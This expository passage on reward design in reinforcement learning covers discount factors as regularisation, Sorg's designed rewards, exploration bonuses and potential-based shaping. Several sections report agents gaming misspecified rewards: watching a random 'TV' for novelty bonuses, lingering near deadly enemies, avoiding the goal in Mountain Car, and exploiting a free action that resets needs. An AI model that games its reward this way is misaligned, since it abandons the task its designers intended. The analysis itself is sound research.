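Jiang and colleagues describe the mistake as overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of a small sample. They count the policies that would be optimal for a given reward function under at least one possible set of transitions. At a discount factor of zero only one policy qualifies, barring ties, because the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The set never shrinks as the discount factor rises. In an environment with 10 states and two actions, it eventually contains at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, unless every state offers the same highest reward. With more policies to choose from, a planner has more chances to find one that looks good only because the model is wrong.

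They turn this into a bound on the loss, the largest difference over all starting states between the return of the best policy and that of the agent's policy. Let L = 1 / (1 − γ) be the agent's planning horizon in steps and L₀ the designer's, so that a discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100. Their bound then reads:

loss ≤ (L₀ − L) · Rmax + 2L² · Rmax · √( ln(2·S·A·P / δ) / 2n )

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, P is the number of policies that could be optimal, and n is the number of samples for each action in each state. Rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, and the agent knows the reward function. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The expression before the plus sign is the loss from looking less far ahead than the designer, and it falls to zero as L approaches L₀. The rest is the loss from errors in the model, which grows at least as fast as the square of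 the horizon and shrinks as samples accumulate.

One can calculate the bound at 95% confidence for an environment with 10 states, two actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ₀ = 0.99. Setting P to its upper limit of 1,024 simplifies the calculation.

| Agent's discount factor | Bound with 1,000 samples per action in each state | Bound with 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| 0.67 | **98.5** | 97.1 |
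| 0.97 | 250 | **85.0** |
| 0.99 | 1,650 | 165 |

The bound is lowest at a discount factor near 0.67 with 1,000 samples and near 0.97 with 100,000. The lowest point is at zero with fewer than about 110 samples, and at the designer's own 0.99 with more than about 1.1 million. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports the same pattern for randomly generated environments, where an intermediate discount factor gives the tightest bound for intermediate amounts of data.

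These numbers show little more than the direction of change. No agent in this environment can lose more than 100 points, so a guarantee that it loses at most 98.5 rules out very few outcomes, and the larger values in the table rule out none.

Jiang and colleagues ran experiments that give better evidence. They generated 1,000 random environments, each with 10 states and two actions. For each environment, they made 1,000 data sets each of 5, 10, 20 and 50 runs, where a run was 10 steps of random actions. They estimated a model from each data set, planned exactly in that model with 11 discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and measured each plan's loss in the true environment using the designer's discount factor of 0.99.

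Loss was typically lowest at an intermediate discount factor, and the best factor rose with the amount of data in almost every environment. The best factor still averaged less than 0.65 with 50 runs. Fifty runs supply about 25 samples for each action in each state. With that many samples, the bound is lowest at a discount factor of zero, so it is too pessimistic about scarce data. The averages are hard to interpret exactly because several discount factors often lead to the same policy in such a small environment, and the researchers broke these ties at random. The loss curves don't depend on tie-breaking, and they show that planning with the designer's own discount factor did worse when data were scarce.

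No single discount factor works best at every data size. In a comparison over 10,000 random environments, low factors did relatively poorly when data were plentiful, and high ones did when data were scarce. Jiang and colleagues used cross-validation to get close to the best fixed factor at every data size. They set aside part of the data, planned on the rest with each candidate factor, and kept the factor whose policy scored best on the held-out data, judged by the designer's discount factor. This is a small-scale version of the search for an optimal reward, and it needs no further trials in the environment.

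A similar pattern appeared when the agent had a correct simulator but could sample only a limited number of possible futures before each move. In the RockSample benchmark, a moderate planning depth scored best with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 sampled futures, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

This is a much clearer case of convergence than Fish-or-Bait. As data grow, the loss from planning with the designer's discount factor goes to zero, and so does the possible gain from using any other discount factor. This is partly because the designer's score doesn't count the time spent gathering the data. If the agent had to use part of its own lifetime to gather samples, it would again have a start-up loss that later experience couldn't make up for. The choice is also narrower, since Jiang and colleagues varied only one number, while Sorg varied three rewards that could each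 be positive or negative.

### What a lower discount factor corrects

Later researchers treat a lower discount factor as a form of regularisation, which means techniques that limit how much a learner fits noise. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) proved that lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty to the quantity the learner minimises, for several methods that, like Q-learning, learn values step by step. In their experiments, the benefit depended strongly on how much data there was, how it was distributed, and how quickly the environment moves an agent around its states, so the number of samples alone is a poor guide to the right discount factor.

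*The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) shows another equivalence for agents that plan with an estimated model. Planning with a lower discount factor gives the same policy as keeping the original factor and mixing every estimated transition with one fixed distribution over next states. An agent that uses 0.9 instead of 0.99 plans as if, at each step, it had about a 9% chance (1 − 0.9/0.99) of landing in a state drawn from that distribution, whatever action it took.

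The drawback is that the 9% is the same for every action in every state. The mixture has the effect of 100 invented observations for an action the agent has tried 1,000 times, but only one for an action it has tried 10 times. As Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, the correction therefore adds the most invented evidence where the agent already has plenty of real evidence. When some actions have far more data than others, a designer may do better to correct the model separately for each action instead of changing the agent's goal.

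Better prior knowledge can also take the place of data. In simulations in *POMRL* (2022), the best discount factor rose when the agent had more samples. It also rose when the number of samples stayed the same and the agent gave more weight to a correct prior estimate of the transitions. The best discount factor seems to depend on how accurate the model is, and more data is one way to improve accuracy. Data may not be enough if the agent can't observe the full state. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) conclude in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that a shorter horizon may be especially useful then.

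The same trade-off appears in language model training. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) studies models that are trained on people's preferences between answers and then evaluated without discounting. Its bound is also the sum of two terms, one that falls as the discount factor rises and another that grows. The second term is proportional to the difference between the trained policy and the best one, so as this difference shrinks, the best discount factor moves towards 1.

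A discount factor below 1 doesn't always make up for a learner's weakness, however. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains reasoning models (language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) to reason more briefly, by setting the discount factor as far below 1 as possible without losing accuracy on the training problems. If the designer wants short reasoning as well as correct answers, the discount expresses part of the objective, and there is no reason for it to disappear as the model gets more data.

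## How the best reward changes with planning, memory and the agent's model of its world

An agent can have all the data it needs and still act badly because it plans too few steps ahead, forgets what it has seen, or has a model that cannot describe its surroundings. Sorg and colleagues built five experiments around such weaknesses in 2010. Four take place in small foraging worlds, where the designer judges the agent by its average reward per step over a very long run. The time the agent spends learning hardly affects that average, so any gain from reward design must come from compensating for a lasting weakness.

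### Planning depth

The simplest world is a grid of nine squares that form three dead-end corridors, joined at their left ends. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's objective gives one point for each worm eaten. The agent sees its own position and the worm's, learns a model from experience, and plans to a depth between 0 and 9.

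The longest trip between two worms takes six moves. Eating takes another step, and the reward comes one step later, so an agent needs a planning depth of eight to find the reward from every square. At depth 4, it can find the reward only when it is at most two moves from the worm, which means it has already reached the entrance to the worm's corridor. Everywhere else, all its actions score the same under the objective, so it moves at random.

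The researchers considered rewards with two parts:

R = β₁ · (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The second part is zero when the agent repeats an action immediately, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. When β₂ is positive, an agent whose plans don't reach the worm tries actions it has not taken recently in that state, so it searches the maze more systematically. When β₁ is 1 and β₂ is 0, the reward equals the objective. The researchers searched for the best weights separately at each planning depth, then compared the best reward with the objective over 200 runs of 200,000 steps.

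Reward design gained nothing at depth 0, where the agent acts at random whatever its reward, or at depths 8 and 9, where the objective already produces the best possible behaviour. In between, the designed reward helped a great deal. At some depths it helped at least as much as two more levels of planning, which in a full search with five actions would mean examining 25 times as many action sequences.

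This experiment supports the convergence claim more cleanly than any other in this group, because the researchers improved one ability, left the others alone, searched for a new reward each time, and continued until the ability was sufficient. But the gain from a designed reward rose before it fell, and Sorg and colleagues suggest that the same might happen with other kinds of limits. An engineer who tested only shallow planners could see the gain grow and wrongly conclude that designed rewards matter more as agents improve. The researchers also never gave a deep planner the reward that was best for a shallow one, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an engineer doesn't search again.

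### A worm the agent cannot see

In another experiment, the agent plans to unlimited depth in the same maze but sees the worm only when standing on it. It keeps no record of which corridors it has checked since its last meal, and its model treats the current observation as the complete state. The table gives the results in worms per step for this experiment and for two worlds that pose different problems for the agent's model.

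| World | Acting at random | Objective as reward | Best designed reward | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Windy world | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

With the objective as its reward, the agent ate fewer than two worms on average in 200,000 steps, while an agent that acts at random eats about 1,200. Sorg reports that the planner tends to get stuck exploring the same location.

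The reason is how the agent builds its model. Suppose the agent has found a worm on one of ten visits to the top corridor. The model then gives every further visit a 10% chance of success, even one right after an empty visit. But a worm stays where it is until the agent eats it, so an empty corridor remains empty until the agent has eaten somewhere else. More failures lower this estimate but never to zero. The model also assumes that an untried action changes nothing, so untried actions look useless. Deeper planning cannot help because the plans are already as long as they can be. Random behaviour does better because it sometimes leads into another corridor.

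The best reward had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions not taken recently. With this reward, the agent ate a worm about every 13 steps. Sorg attributes the large second weight to errors in the agent's model, because the bonus has to outweigh the model's mistaken predictions of food nearby as well as encourage exploration. Unlike some bonuses, this one can't fade with experience, because the worm moves each time the agent eats and the agent has to search again.

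The reference agent for this world remembers where it has looked. It learns a model that includes the hidden worm, keeps a probability for each place the worm could be, and accounts for future changes in those probabilities when it plans. Its score is what perfect search should give. An agent that takes the shortest route and never rechecks an empty corridor needs 8.67 steps per worm on average, or 0.1154 worms per step. The agent with the designed reward reached about 65% of that rate.

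With unlimited planning, the agent did not need the designed reward when the worm was visible, but it still gained 0.0745 from that reward when the worm was hidden, because it was limited by memory rather than planning. Memory would remove the need for the bonus, but the agent would then have to plan over beliefs. This takes more computation, because there are often far more possible beliefs about a world than positions in it. An engineer who adds memory on a fixed computer may therefore have to reduce planning depth, and a designed reward could then become useful to compensate for the shallower planning.

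### Places the agent models badly

In the dark room world, the worm alternates between the top-right and bottom-right corners. A room of two squares lies in the middle, and the agent's position sensor gives the same reading in both. Each move has a 10% chance of sending the agent in a random direction instead. The agent again plans to unlimited depth, with a model that treats the sensor reading as the agent's true position.

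Moving up or down inside the room doesn't change the reading, so the agent cannot learn how to cross the room. Because the agent has sometimes come out on one side and sometimes on the other, its model includes some chance of coming out on the other side each time it leaves. With the objective as its reward, the agent therefore keeps entering and leaving on the same side, even though it could reach the worm by walking around the room.

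The researchers added a measure of the model's recent errors to the reward. For each possible outcome of a move, the error is the actual result (1 if the outcome happens, 0 if it doesn't) minus the predicted probability. The agent keeps a moving average of these errors and squares it. This distinguishes errors due to chance from errors due to a wrong model. If the model correctly gives a move a 90% chance of success, the error for success is +0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 the tenth time, which averages zero. If the model gives the far exit a 50% chance and the agent keeps coming out on the near side, the error for the far exit is −0.5 every time.

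The best reward put a weight of 0.267 on eating and −0.963 on this measure of error, so the agent stayed out of the room and took the long way round. A small bonus for unfamiliar actions, with a weight of 0.047, encouraged it to build a model. Without that bonus, a penalty for bad predictions could discourage an agent whose model is still bad everywhere. The designed reward reached 99% of the score of the best agent that avoids the room. A fully capable agent could score higher than that best agent, since it would probably go through the room.

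The windy world has a fan in its bottom-middle square that blows away from the worm. A move from that square fails 95% of the time and the wind pushes the agent back. The agent's model assumes that its next position doesn't depend on where the worm is, which is false only at the fan. With the objective as its reward, the agent tries to push through, although walking around would be faster. The best designed reward again penalised errors heavily and more than doubled the score.

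These penalties depend on the agent's prediction errors, not on the room or the fan. If an engineer gave the agent a model that could distinguish the two dark squares and restarted its record of errors, its predictions would improve with experience and most of the penalty would disappear. A fixed penalty for entering the room would still keep the improved agent out. So a designer who expects to improve an agent has a reason to base its reward directly on the agent's weakness, if the agent can measure that weakness.

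### Moving a reward to another world

Sorg and colleagues found almost the same best weights for the dark room and the windy world, and they tested each reward in the other world. The dark-room reward scored 0.0782 in the windy world, compared with 0.0806 for the reward found there. The windy-world reward did no measurably worse in the dark room than the dark-room reward. A rounded version, with weights of 0.25, −1 and 0.05, scored 0.0896 in the dark room and 0.0801 in the windy world.

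The researchers call this a small and preliminary illustration. Both worlds contained a place that the agent's model could not represent but that the agent could walk around. The agent was also the same in both worlds, so the illustration did not test whether a reward carries over to a different agent. Booth et al. (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, confirmed in computational experiments that designers can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, and they also observed experts doing this.

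Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested a reward found by automated search on a new task and then with a new action. The reward gives simulated agents four needs, which they relieve by seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, or operating a door or box. The agent earns reward when its total need falls. The search tuned the strength of each need on two tasks with keys and doors. On a third task, which the search had not used, agents trained with the winning reward did better than agents trained on the task's own reward alone. But they solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs, while agents trained with a hand-designed reward solved it in all 20. Besides exploration, the hand-designed reward counted only picking up a key and opening the locked door on this task. The two rewards also differed in how the needs grew back, so the choice of events may not explain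 the whole difference.

Metoyer then gave the agent a free action that set all its needs to zero. Its average success rate over training on one of the original tasks fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below that of an agent without the extra reward. The task was no harder, and the agent was in one sense more capable, since it had a new action and kept all its old ones. But the new action gave it an easier way to earn its reward, which the search could not have accounted for because the action did not exist yet.

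### The acrobot

For their last experiment, Sorg and colleagues used a standard test problem called the acrobot, a simulated two-part arm that hangs from a fixed joint and has a motor only at its elbow. The agent has to swing the tip above a line one arm's length above the fixed joint. The designer counts the total steps the agent needs to do this 50 times, so learning speed matters. The objective gives −1 at every step.

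The agent is a Q-learner. Because the arm's angles and speeds vary continuously, the agent cannot keep a table entry for every state. It divides each quantity into k intervals, in 48 overlapping layers, and adds up a learned number from each layer. With a larger k, the agent can make finer distinctions, but it learns less about similar positions from its experience in any one position.

The candidate rewards combined a constant with the tip's height h, which ranges from −1 to 1. The tip reaches the goal at h = 0.5. The best reward was approximately −0.1 + h at every resolution tested. It reduced the number of steps at every resolution except k = 2, where the agent's estimates were too coarse to use the height. From many starting resolutions, changing the reward helped more than choosing a better resolution.

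The best reward did not move towards the objective as resolution increased, probably because rewarding height mainly helps with slow learning. The objective penalizes each step equally whether the tip is high up or the arm is hanging down, so the agent gets no sign of progress until it succeeds. Finer intervals don't change this, and may make learning even slower by giving the agent more numbers to learn. Resolution is an ability, but increasing it does not necessarily make the agent better at the task.

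The same reward could also become harmful for a much better learner. It is positive whenever h is above 0.1, and an attempt ends when h passes 0.5. The agent does not discount, so if it could keep h above 0.1 on average without ever passing 0.5, it would earn more by never finishing. The researchers did not report this problem, and the arm's mechanics may rule it out. Still, one reward being best at every tested resolution is only weak evidence about learners that can control the arm far more precisely.

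### When finding a reward uses up planning time

None of the five experiments counted the computation used to search for a reward, so they show only weak mitigation. For strong mitigation, an agent that divides its computation between searching for a reward and planning must outperform a conventional agent that uses the same total amount on planning alone.

Bratman and colleagues tested this by adding a second program that learns from the designer's objective and adjusts the planner's reward while the planner acts. In a foraging world of 15 squares, they compared planners of depth 3 to 11 with and without this program, and measured the computing time per decision. Below about 0.22 milliseconds, a shallower planner that also learned its reward did better than a deeper conventional one. Above that, the conventional planner did better, even before it reached depth 11, where it acted optimally.

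They repeated the comparison with UCT, a planner that samples possible futures and concentrates on promising ones. When they gave the agent a correct model of a larger foraging world, learning the reward helped if planning time was below about 8 milliseconds per decision. When the agent had to learn its own model, learning the reward helped at every amount of planning they tried, including 1,000 sampled futures of 35 steps each. They attribute this partly to rewards that made the agent keep exploring and so learn its model faster, since more planning time could not replace missing experience.

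One of their results fits this pattern less well. In a version with dark rooms, the supplied model was wrong, but learning the reward clearly helped only at time budgets below about 2 milliseconds. A flaw in the model is therefore not always what limits the agent's score, and one has to measure its effect.

In a simulated taxi task, the second program learned to set useful subgoals when the planner had a fixed model, but did poorly when the planner was learning its own. The researchers suspect that the planner's changing behaviour misled the program. Any search for an agent's best reward may have the same problem if the agent improves quickly.

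In Othello, the learned reward gave a weight to each square, and the agents played 30,000 games in each trial against a fixed opponent. Learning the reward nearly doubled the time per move at the largest setting, but the agent that learned its reward still won more at equal time per move. Games on the full board can last 60 moves and the planners looked at most 25 ahead, so planning was limited throughout. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2016) extended the method to Atari video games, using a neural network to compute a bonus from the screen image. The learned bonuses significantly improved UCT there too, and made up for some of its computational limits.

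### The limit that binds

The claim that the best reward approaches the designer's objective as the agent grows more capable holds only if "more capable" means that the engineer has removed whatever limits the agent's score on that objective. Greater planning depth did this when the worm was visible but could not when it was hidden. To look for the limit, an engineer can keep the objective as the agent's reward, improve one ability, and check whether the score rises.

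The check can mislead when two limits hold the agent back at once. An agent that remembers every corridor it has searched but plans only two steps ahead still cannot plan a route to the next one. Improving only its memory or only its planning depth might then change little, although improving both would make the designed reward unnecessary. An improvement can even lower the score, as Jiang and colleagues found when planners looked further ahead in models estimated from too little data. The seemingly stronger agent then makes more errors for a designed reward, or a shorter planning horizon, to correct.

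With this meaning of "capable", the convergence claim follows from the bound on the gain, but it is less informative. A particular improvement, such as a larger model or longer training, may or may not reduce the agent's shortfall on the objective. In the maze, one can calculate the best possible score and so measure the shortfall. For most large systems nobody knows the best possible score, so an engineer can only keep testing whether some other reward still works better than using the objective itself as the reward.

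## Exploration bonuses and learners that explore well without them

Many agents choose the action that looks best on present evidence and ignore the value of what they would learn from it. Engineers often compensate with an exploration bonus. A Bayes-optimal learner needs no bonus because it already accounts for its future learning when it plans.

### What information is worth

A bandit is a decision problem with several levers, or arms, that pay out differently. Suppose an agent has ten pulls on a two-armed bandit. Arm A pays 0.6 every time. Arm B is equally likely to pay 1 every time or nothing every time.

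A planner that uses average rewards values B at 0.5 per pull, so it always pulls A and earns 6 in total. A Bayes-optimal learner also considers what it would do after seeing the result of B's first pull. If B yields a reward, it pulls B nine more times and earns 10. If not, it switches to A and earns 5.4. Trying B first therefore earns 7.7 on average. Compared with pulling A, the first pull of B lowers immediate expected reward by 0.1 but raises later expected reward by 1.8, because half the time the agent gains an extra 0.4 on each of the nine remaining pulls.

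The learner can use the same calculation to decide when to stop exploring. With n pulls left, trying B is worth 0.8n − 0.3 and staying with A is worth 0.6n, so B is worth trying with two pulls left but not with one.

An engineer could instead give the averaging planner a bonus of 0.2 for pulling B while B is untried. B then scores 0.7, so the planner tries it immediately and earns the full 7.7 on average. But the planner would also try B with only one pull left, when the information is useless, and would lose 0.1 on average. A Bayes-optimal learner with the same bonus would make the same mistake, because its plan already accounts for the value of the information and the bonus counts it again.

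*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) gives an example with a longer horizon. A caterpillar hatches on a weed that yields 21 points per step. It loses 5 points each time it moves to or from a nearby bush. The bush has a 10% chance of yielding 150 points per step and a 90% chance of yielding nothing. At a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420. A planner that ignores future learning compares this with moving to the bush for good, which is worth 280, so it never moves. But checking the bush and coming back if it is empty is worth 600.

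At a discount factor of 0.8, checking is worth about 100.5 and staying is worth 105, so even a Bayes-optimal caterpillar stays on the weed. One time in ten, it misses a far better bush. A Bayes-optimal learner explores only as much as its objective justifies, which may be too little to find the best behaviour.

### Why most agents cannot plan this way

An agent that plans for its own learning has to consider every belief it might come to hold. In a bandit with two arms, for example, each arm wins with some unknown probability, and the agent's belief depends on how many wins and losses it has seen on each. These counts have 1,001 possible combinations over ten pulls, about 4.6 million over 100 pulls, and about 3 × 10²² over 100 pulls with ten arms. In a maze, every action in every square can have its own record, and the agent has to plan over every combination of these records and its position.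 As Sorg notes, an agent may rarely or never return to a belief it has held before, so it can't reuse earlier calculations.

A common shortcut is to average the possible environments into one model, plan as if that model were final, and update it after each step. This keeps planning manageable, but it leaves out the value of information. An exploration bonus can restore some of that value with almost no extra computation.

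In 2009, Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng proposed a bonus of β / (n + 1), where n is the number of times the agent has taken an action in a state and β is a weight. They proved that, with a suitable β, an averaging planner with this bonus comes close to Bayes-optimal behaviour after a manageable number of steps. Their proof assumes that the agent knows the rewards and that what it learns about one action in one state reveals nothing about any other.

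Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, removed the second assumption by measuring the agent's uncertainty directly:

bonus(s, a) = β_R · σ_R(s, a) + β_T · √( Σ σ²_T(s′ | s, a) )

Here σ_R is the standard deviation, under the agent's current belief, of the average reward for taking action a in state s. σ²_T is the variance, under the same belief, of the probability of reaching state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Both measure the agent's ignorance of the world rather than the world's randomness. An agent that has tossed a fair coin 1,000 times still cannot predict the next toss, but it is almost certain that the probability of heads is one half, so its bonus for tossing the coin is close to zero.

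The formula comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which says that a quantity lies k or more standard deviations from its average with probability at most 1/k². A bonus of enough standard deviations therefore covers the model's likely errors, so the agent does not underrate any uncertain option. When the agent tries one, either the option is as good as estimated or the agent learns that it is not. Sorg and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a slightly modified version of their agent acts almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps.

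This guarantee compares the agent with the best behaviour in its actual environment, whereas Kolter and Ng compare their agent with a Bayes-optimal learner, which may stop exploring sooner. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Kolter and Ng's method is the faster of the two.

The proof also requires very large weights. With 10 states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and 80% confidence, β_T is about 24,000, although no reward exceeds 1. In their experiments, Sorg and colleagues instead searched for the best weights, and chose 0.24 for the harder of two tasks.

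### The chain and the Wumpus

The first task is a chain of five states. One action moves the agent along the chain and gives a reward of 1 for each step it stays at the far end. The other returns it to the start and gives a reward of 0.2. With probability 0.2, the agent slips and its action has the other action's effect. An agent that always tries to move forward earns 3,677 points on average over 1,000 steps. The table lists the scores for agents that begin with different amounts of knowledge.

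| What the agent doesn't know at the start | No bonus | 1/n bonus | 1/√n bonus | Variance bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slip probability | 3,642 | 3,645 | 3,645 | 3,645 |
| A slip probability for each action | 3,257 | 3,642 | 3,642 | 3,637 |
| Where any action leads | 3,078 | 3,430 | 3,462 | 3,465 |

The standard errors are between 20 and 50 points, so the three bonuses are about equally good. When the agent has only one number to learn, it scores just 35 points below the best possible score without a bonus, so reward design can add almost nothing. In the other two rows, a bonus raises the score by up to about 385 points. Prior knowledge can therefore remove the need for a bonus even when the planner stays the same.

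The second task, adapted from the old computer game Hunt the Wumpus, punishes careless exploration. A monster hides in a cave of 16 squares, and most of the other squares have a 20% chance of containing a deadly pit. The agent smells the monster from a neighbouring square and feels a breeze next to a pit. It has one arrow to kill the monster with. Killing the monster earns 1 point, dying or missing earns nothing, and any other step loses 0.01 points. Each episode takes place in a new cave, so an agent that dies learns nothing it can use in the next episode.

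Without a bonus, the agent averaged 0.266 points per episode. The two bonuses based on visit counts raised this average only to 0.293 and 0.291, but the variance bonus raised it to 0.508. A breeze in one square changes the chance of a pit in several others, and only the variance bonus accounts for such connections. With a larger weight on the 1/√n bonus, the agent spent most of its time on safe actions such as turning in circles, from which it learned nothing about the cave.

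The agent with the variance bonus still explored too much, sometimes going on to find a few more pits after it had located the monster. Sorg and colleagues give no score for a Bayes-optimal learner in this task, so it's unclear how much of the possible improvement the bonus achieved.

### How a bonus fades

As the agent gains experience, the count-based and variance-based bonuses shrink towards zero, so the agent reward moves towards the designer's objective. In the fishing experiment, by contrast, agents with the longest lives did best with a heavy penalty for worms, even though the designer values them. The bonuses shrink at different rates. After 99 visits, Kolter and Ng's bonus has fallen to 1% of its starting value, while one proportional to 1/√(n + 1) is still at 10%.

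But these bonuses fade as the agent gathers data, regardless of how well it plans. If an engineer replaces the averaging planner with one that is closer to Bayes-optimal, the formula still gives the same bonus after ten visits. The new agent already accounts for much of the value of learning, so it explores too much unless the engineer also lowers the bonus's weight.

### Bonuses that never run out

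Visit counts are of little use to an agent that plays a video game from the screen image, because it almost never sees exactly the same image twice. Researchers have therefore used other measures of novelty. In one method, Curiosity, a model is trained to predict what the agent will observe next, and the agent receives a bonus equal to the model's error. As the model improves, the bonus should disappear in familiar places.

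This fails if the agent can reach something that stays unpredictable, such as a television that changes channels at random. Lidayan and colleagues reproduced the problem with a Q-learning agent in a row of eight states. The only real reward, 1 point, was at the far end. In two states near the start, the agent could "watch TV", which left it in either of the two with equal probability. Even the best prediction is wrong half the time, so at a bonus weight of 4, watching TV earns the agent an average bonus of 1 per step indefinitely. At this weight or above, the agent reliably learned to watch TV and collected almost none of the real reward. A variance bonus would fade here, because the agent would soon become certain that the two outcomes are equally likely.

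Yuri Burda and colleagues designed random network distillation (RND) partly to avoid this problem. It trains one neural network to match the output of a second, fixed network for the current screen. The bonus is the size of the first network's error, which is large for unfamiliar screens. The bonus for watching a TV that flips between a few channels therefore soon shrinks, but a TV with an endless supply of new pictures would keep producing one.

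RND helped agents make progress in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent has to survive a long series of obstacles before it scores anything. Burda and colleagues noticed agents "dancing with skulls", deliberately staying close to deadly enemies. One likely reason is that close encounters are rare and often fatal, so the agent has seen few of them and keeps earning a bonus for them.

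These agents maximise r + λb, where r is the task reward, b is the bonus and λ is its weight. If b never fades and λ stays above zero, the behaviour that maximises the sum may not maximise r. For example, if watching TV gives an average bonus of 1 per step, the agent maximises the sum by watching for ever once λ exceeds the task reward it could earn per step elsewhere. More training makes this worse, because a weak agent may never find the TV or may wander away from it, but a strong one will stay.

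### Bonuses that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Lidayan and colleagues treat every bonus as a reward in the Bayes-optimal learner's problem, where the state includes the agent's whole history. They split the value of such a state into the value of information and the value of opportunity. The value of information is how much better the agent can expect to do from its current position because of what it has learned. The value of opportunity is what that position would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing. Watching a TV that shows random pictures adds to neither, however surprising the pictures are. Searching an empty part of a maze adds to the value of information, because the agent has less left to search.

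A bonus misleads a learner when it doesn't match these values. A penalty for surprise, for example, signals that unpredictable places are worth little. This can keep a self-driving car away from erratic drivers, but in a safe building it can leave an agent staring at a blank wall.

Lidayan and colleagues also prove which bonuses are certain to leave a Bayes-optimal learner unharmed. They extend potential-based shaping, which attaches a score to each state, by attaching a score φ to each history h:

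bonus at step t = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

When the agent adds up these bonuses with discounting, each score is added once and subtracted once, except the starting score, which is the same whatever the agent does. They show that for any other kind of bonus, there is an environment in which the bonus changes the best way to learn.

The cancellation requires the discounted score to go to zero in the long run, as it does if scores are bounded. Without this condition, one could write any bonus in this form by letting φ grow fast enough.

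In the two-armed bandit, φ could be 0.2 once the agent has tried B and return to zero after the last pull. The agent receives 0.2 when it first tries B and loses 0.2 at the end. If it has only one pull left, it gains and loses the 0.2 on the same pull, so B is worth 0.5 again and a Bayes-optimal learner correctly pulls A. The bonus can still help an agent that doesn't look far enough ahead to foresee the loss.

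They tested the idea on a program that trains other learners. Each learner had ten pulls on a new bandit, where one arm paid with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. At first the learners switched arms too often, so the researchers tried a bonus based on how often a learner had pulled the first arm that paid. When they used this count directly as the bonus, the program settled on learners that stayed with that arm even when it was the bad one and kept failing. When they used the count as φ instead, the program found good learners sooner than it did without a bonus, and it still reached the optimal strategy.

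Most engineers train an agent to act well in one environment and don't mind how it learned. For this case, Lidayan and colleagues also prove that if φ never falls and has an upper limit, the best behaviour under the combined reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best behaviour for the task. Because φ can rise by only a limited amount in total, it eventually adds almost nothing to the reward.

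An experiment with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10, shows how this works. Let φ be c, the number of different levers the agent has tried so far. With a discount factor of 0.9, pulling a lever it has tried before gives a bonus of −0.1c, and pulling a new one gives 0.9 − 0.1c. The bonus for a new lever is therefore always 0.9 higher. Once the agent has tried every lever, each pull gives a bonus of −10, so the bonus no longer favours any lever.

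The agent with this bonus tried more levers and then learned to pull the right one every time. An agent with a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls kept switching between the right lever and others. This was a sensible response to its reward, because pulling ten different levers in turn, including the right one, earns about 24 per step if variety is measured with natural logarithms, compared with 10 for pulling only the right lever.

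The researchers obtained similar results in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The agent loses 1 point per step, and an attempt ends at the goal or after 200 steps. A bonus of four times the car's distance from the bottom taught the agent to stay uphill and avoid the goal. More than 0.25 units from the bottom, the bonus exceeds the step penalty, so reaching the goal forfeits further points. Using the current distance as φ removed this problem but didn't speed up learning. Using a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far sped up learning, and the agent learned to reach the goal.

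The experiments are small, and the second theorem doesn't establish how long an agent must train before the bonus stops mattering. The condition that φ never falls also excludes prediction error, which rises and falls as the agent moves around. Lidayan and colleagues handled Curiosity by splitting it into two parts, one that uses the error of a fixed model as a score for each state and one that uses the best accuracy the learning model has reached so far. With both parts, the agent in the TV experiment found the real reward sooner than it did without a bonus. A designer has to work out such a conversion by hand for each measure of novelty.

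### The evidence from Atari games

Bonuses became popular after they did well in a few Atari games with very rare rewards. Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues then tested them across the whole Atari collection and found that they did not consistently outperform simple random exploration. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) found the same in 61 games. They estimated a 0.49 probability that an agent with an RND bonus outscored one without it (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52). The bonus helped a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge but hurt performance in James Bond, so an average over games combines large gains in some with losses in others.

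Their remedy adjusts the weight of the bonus during training. They train one policy on the task reward alone and another on the task reward plus the bonus. The method puts more weight on the task if the second policy earns less task reward than the first, and more on the bonus if it earns more. The resulting agent outscored the one without a bonus with probability 0.65, and one whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule with probability 0.59.

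In most games the weight on the task reward rose over time, as one would expect if agents need less help exploring once they have found some reward, but in a few games it fell. In Carnival, a late increase in exploration coincided with a jump in the score. So the best agent reward doesn't always move steadily towards the objective while an agent trains, even if the bonus eventually becomes unnecessary.

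Chen and colleagues found less consistent gains with a different novelty measure. Their method also lacks a proof that it leaves the best behaviour unchanged, as Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*.

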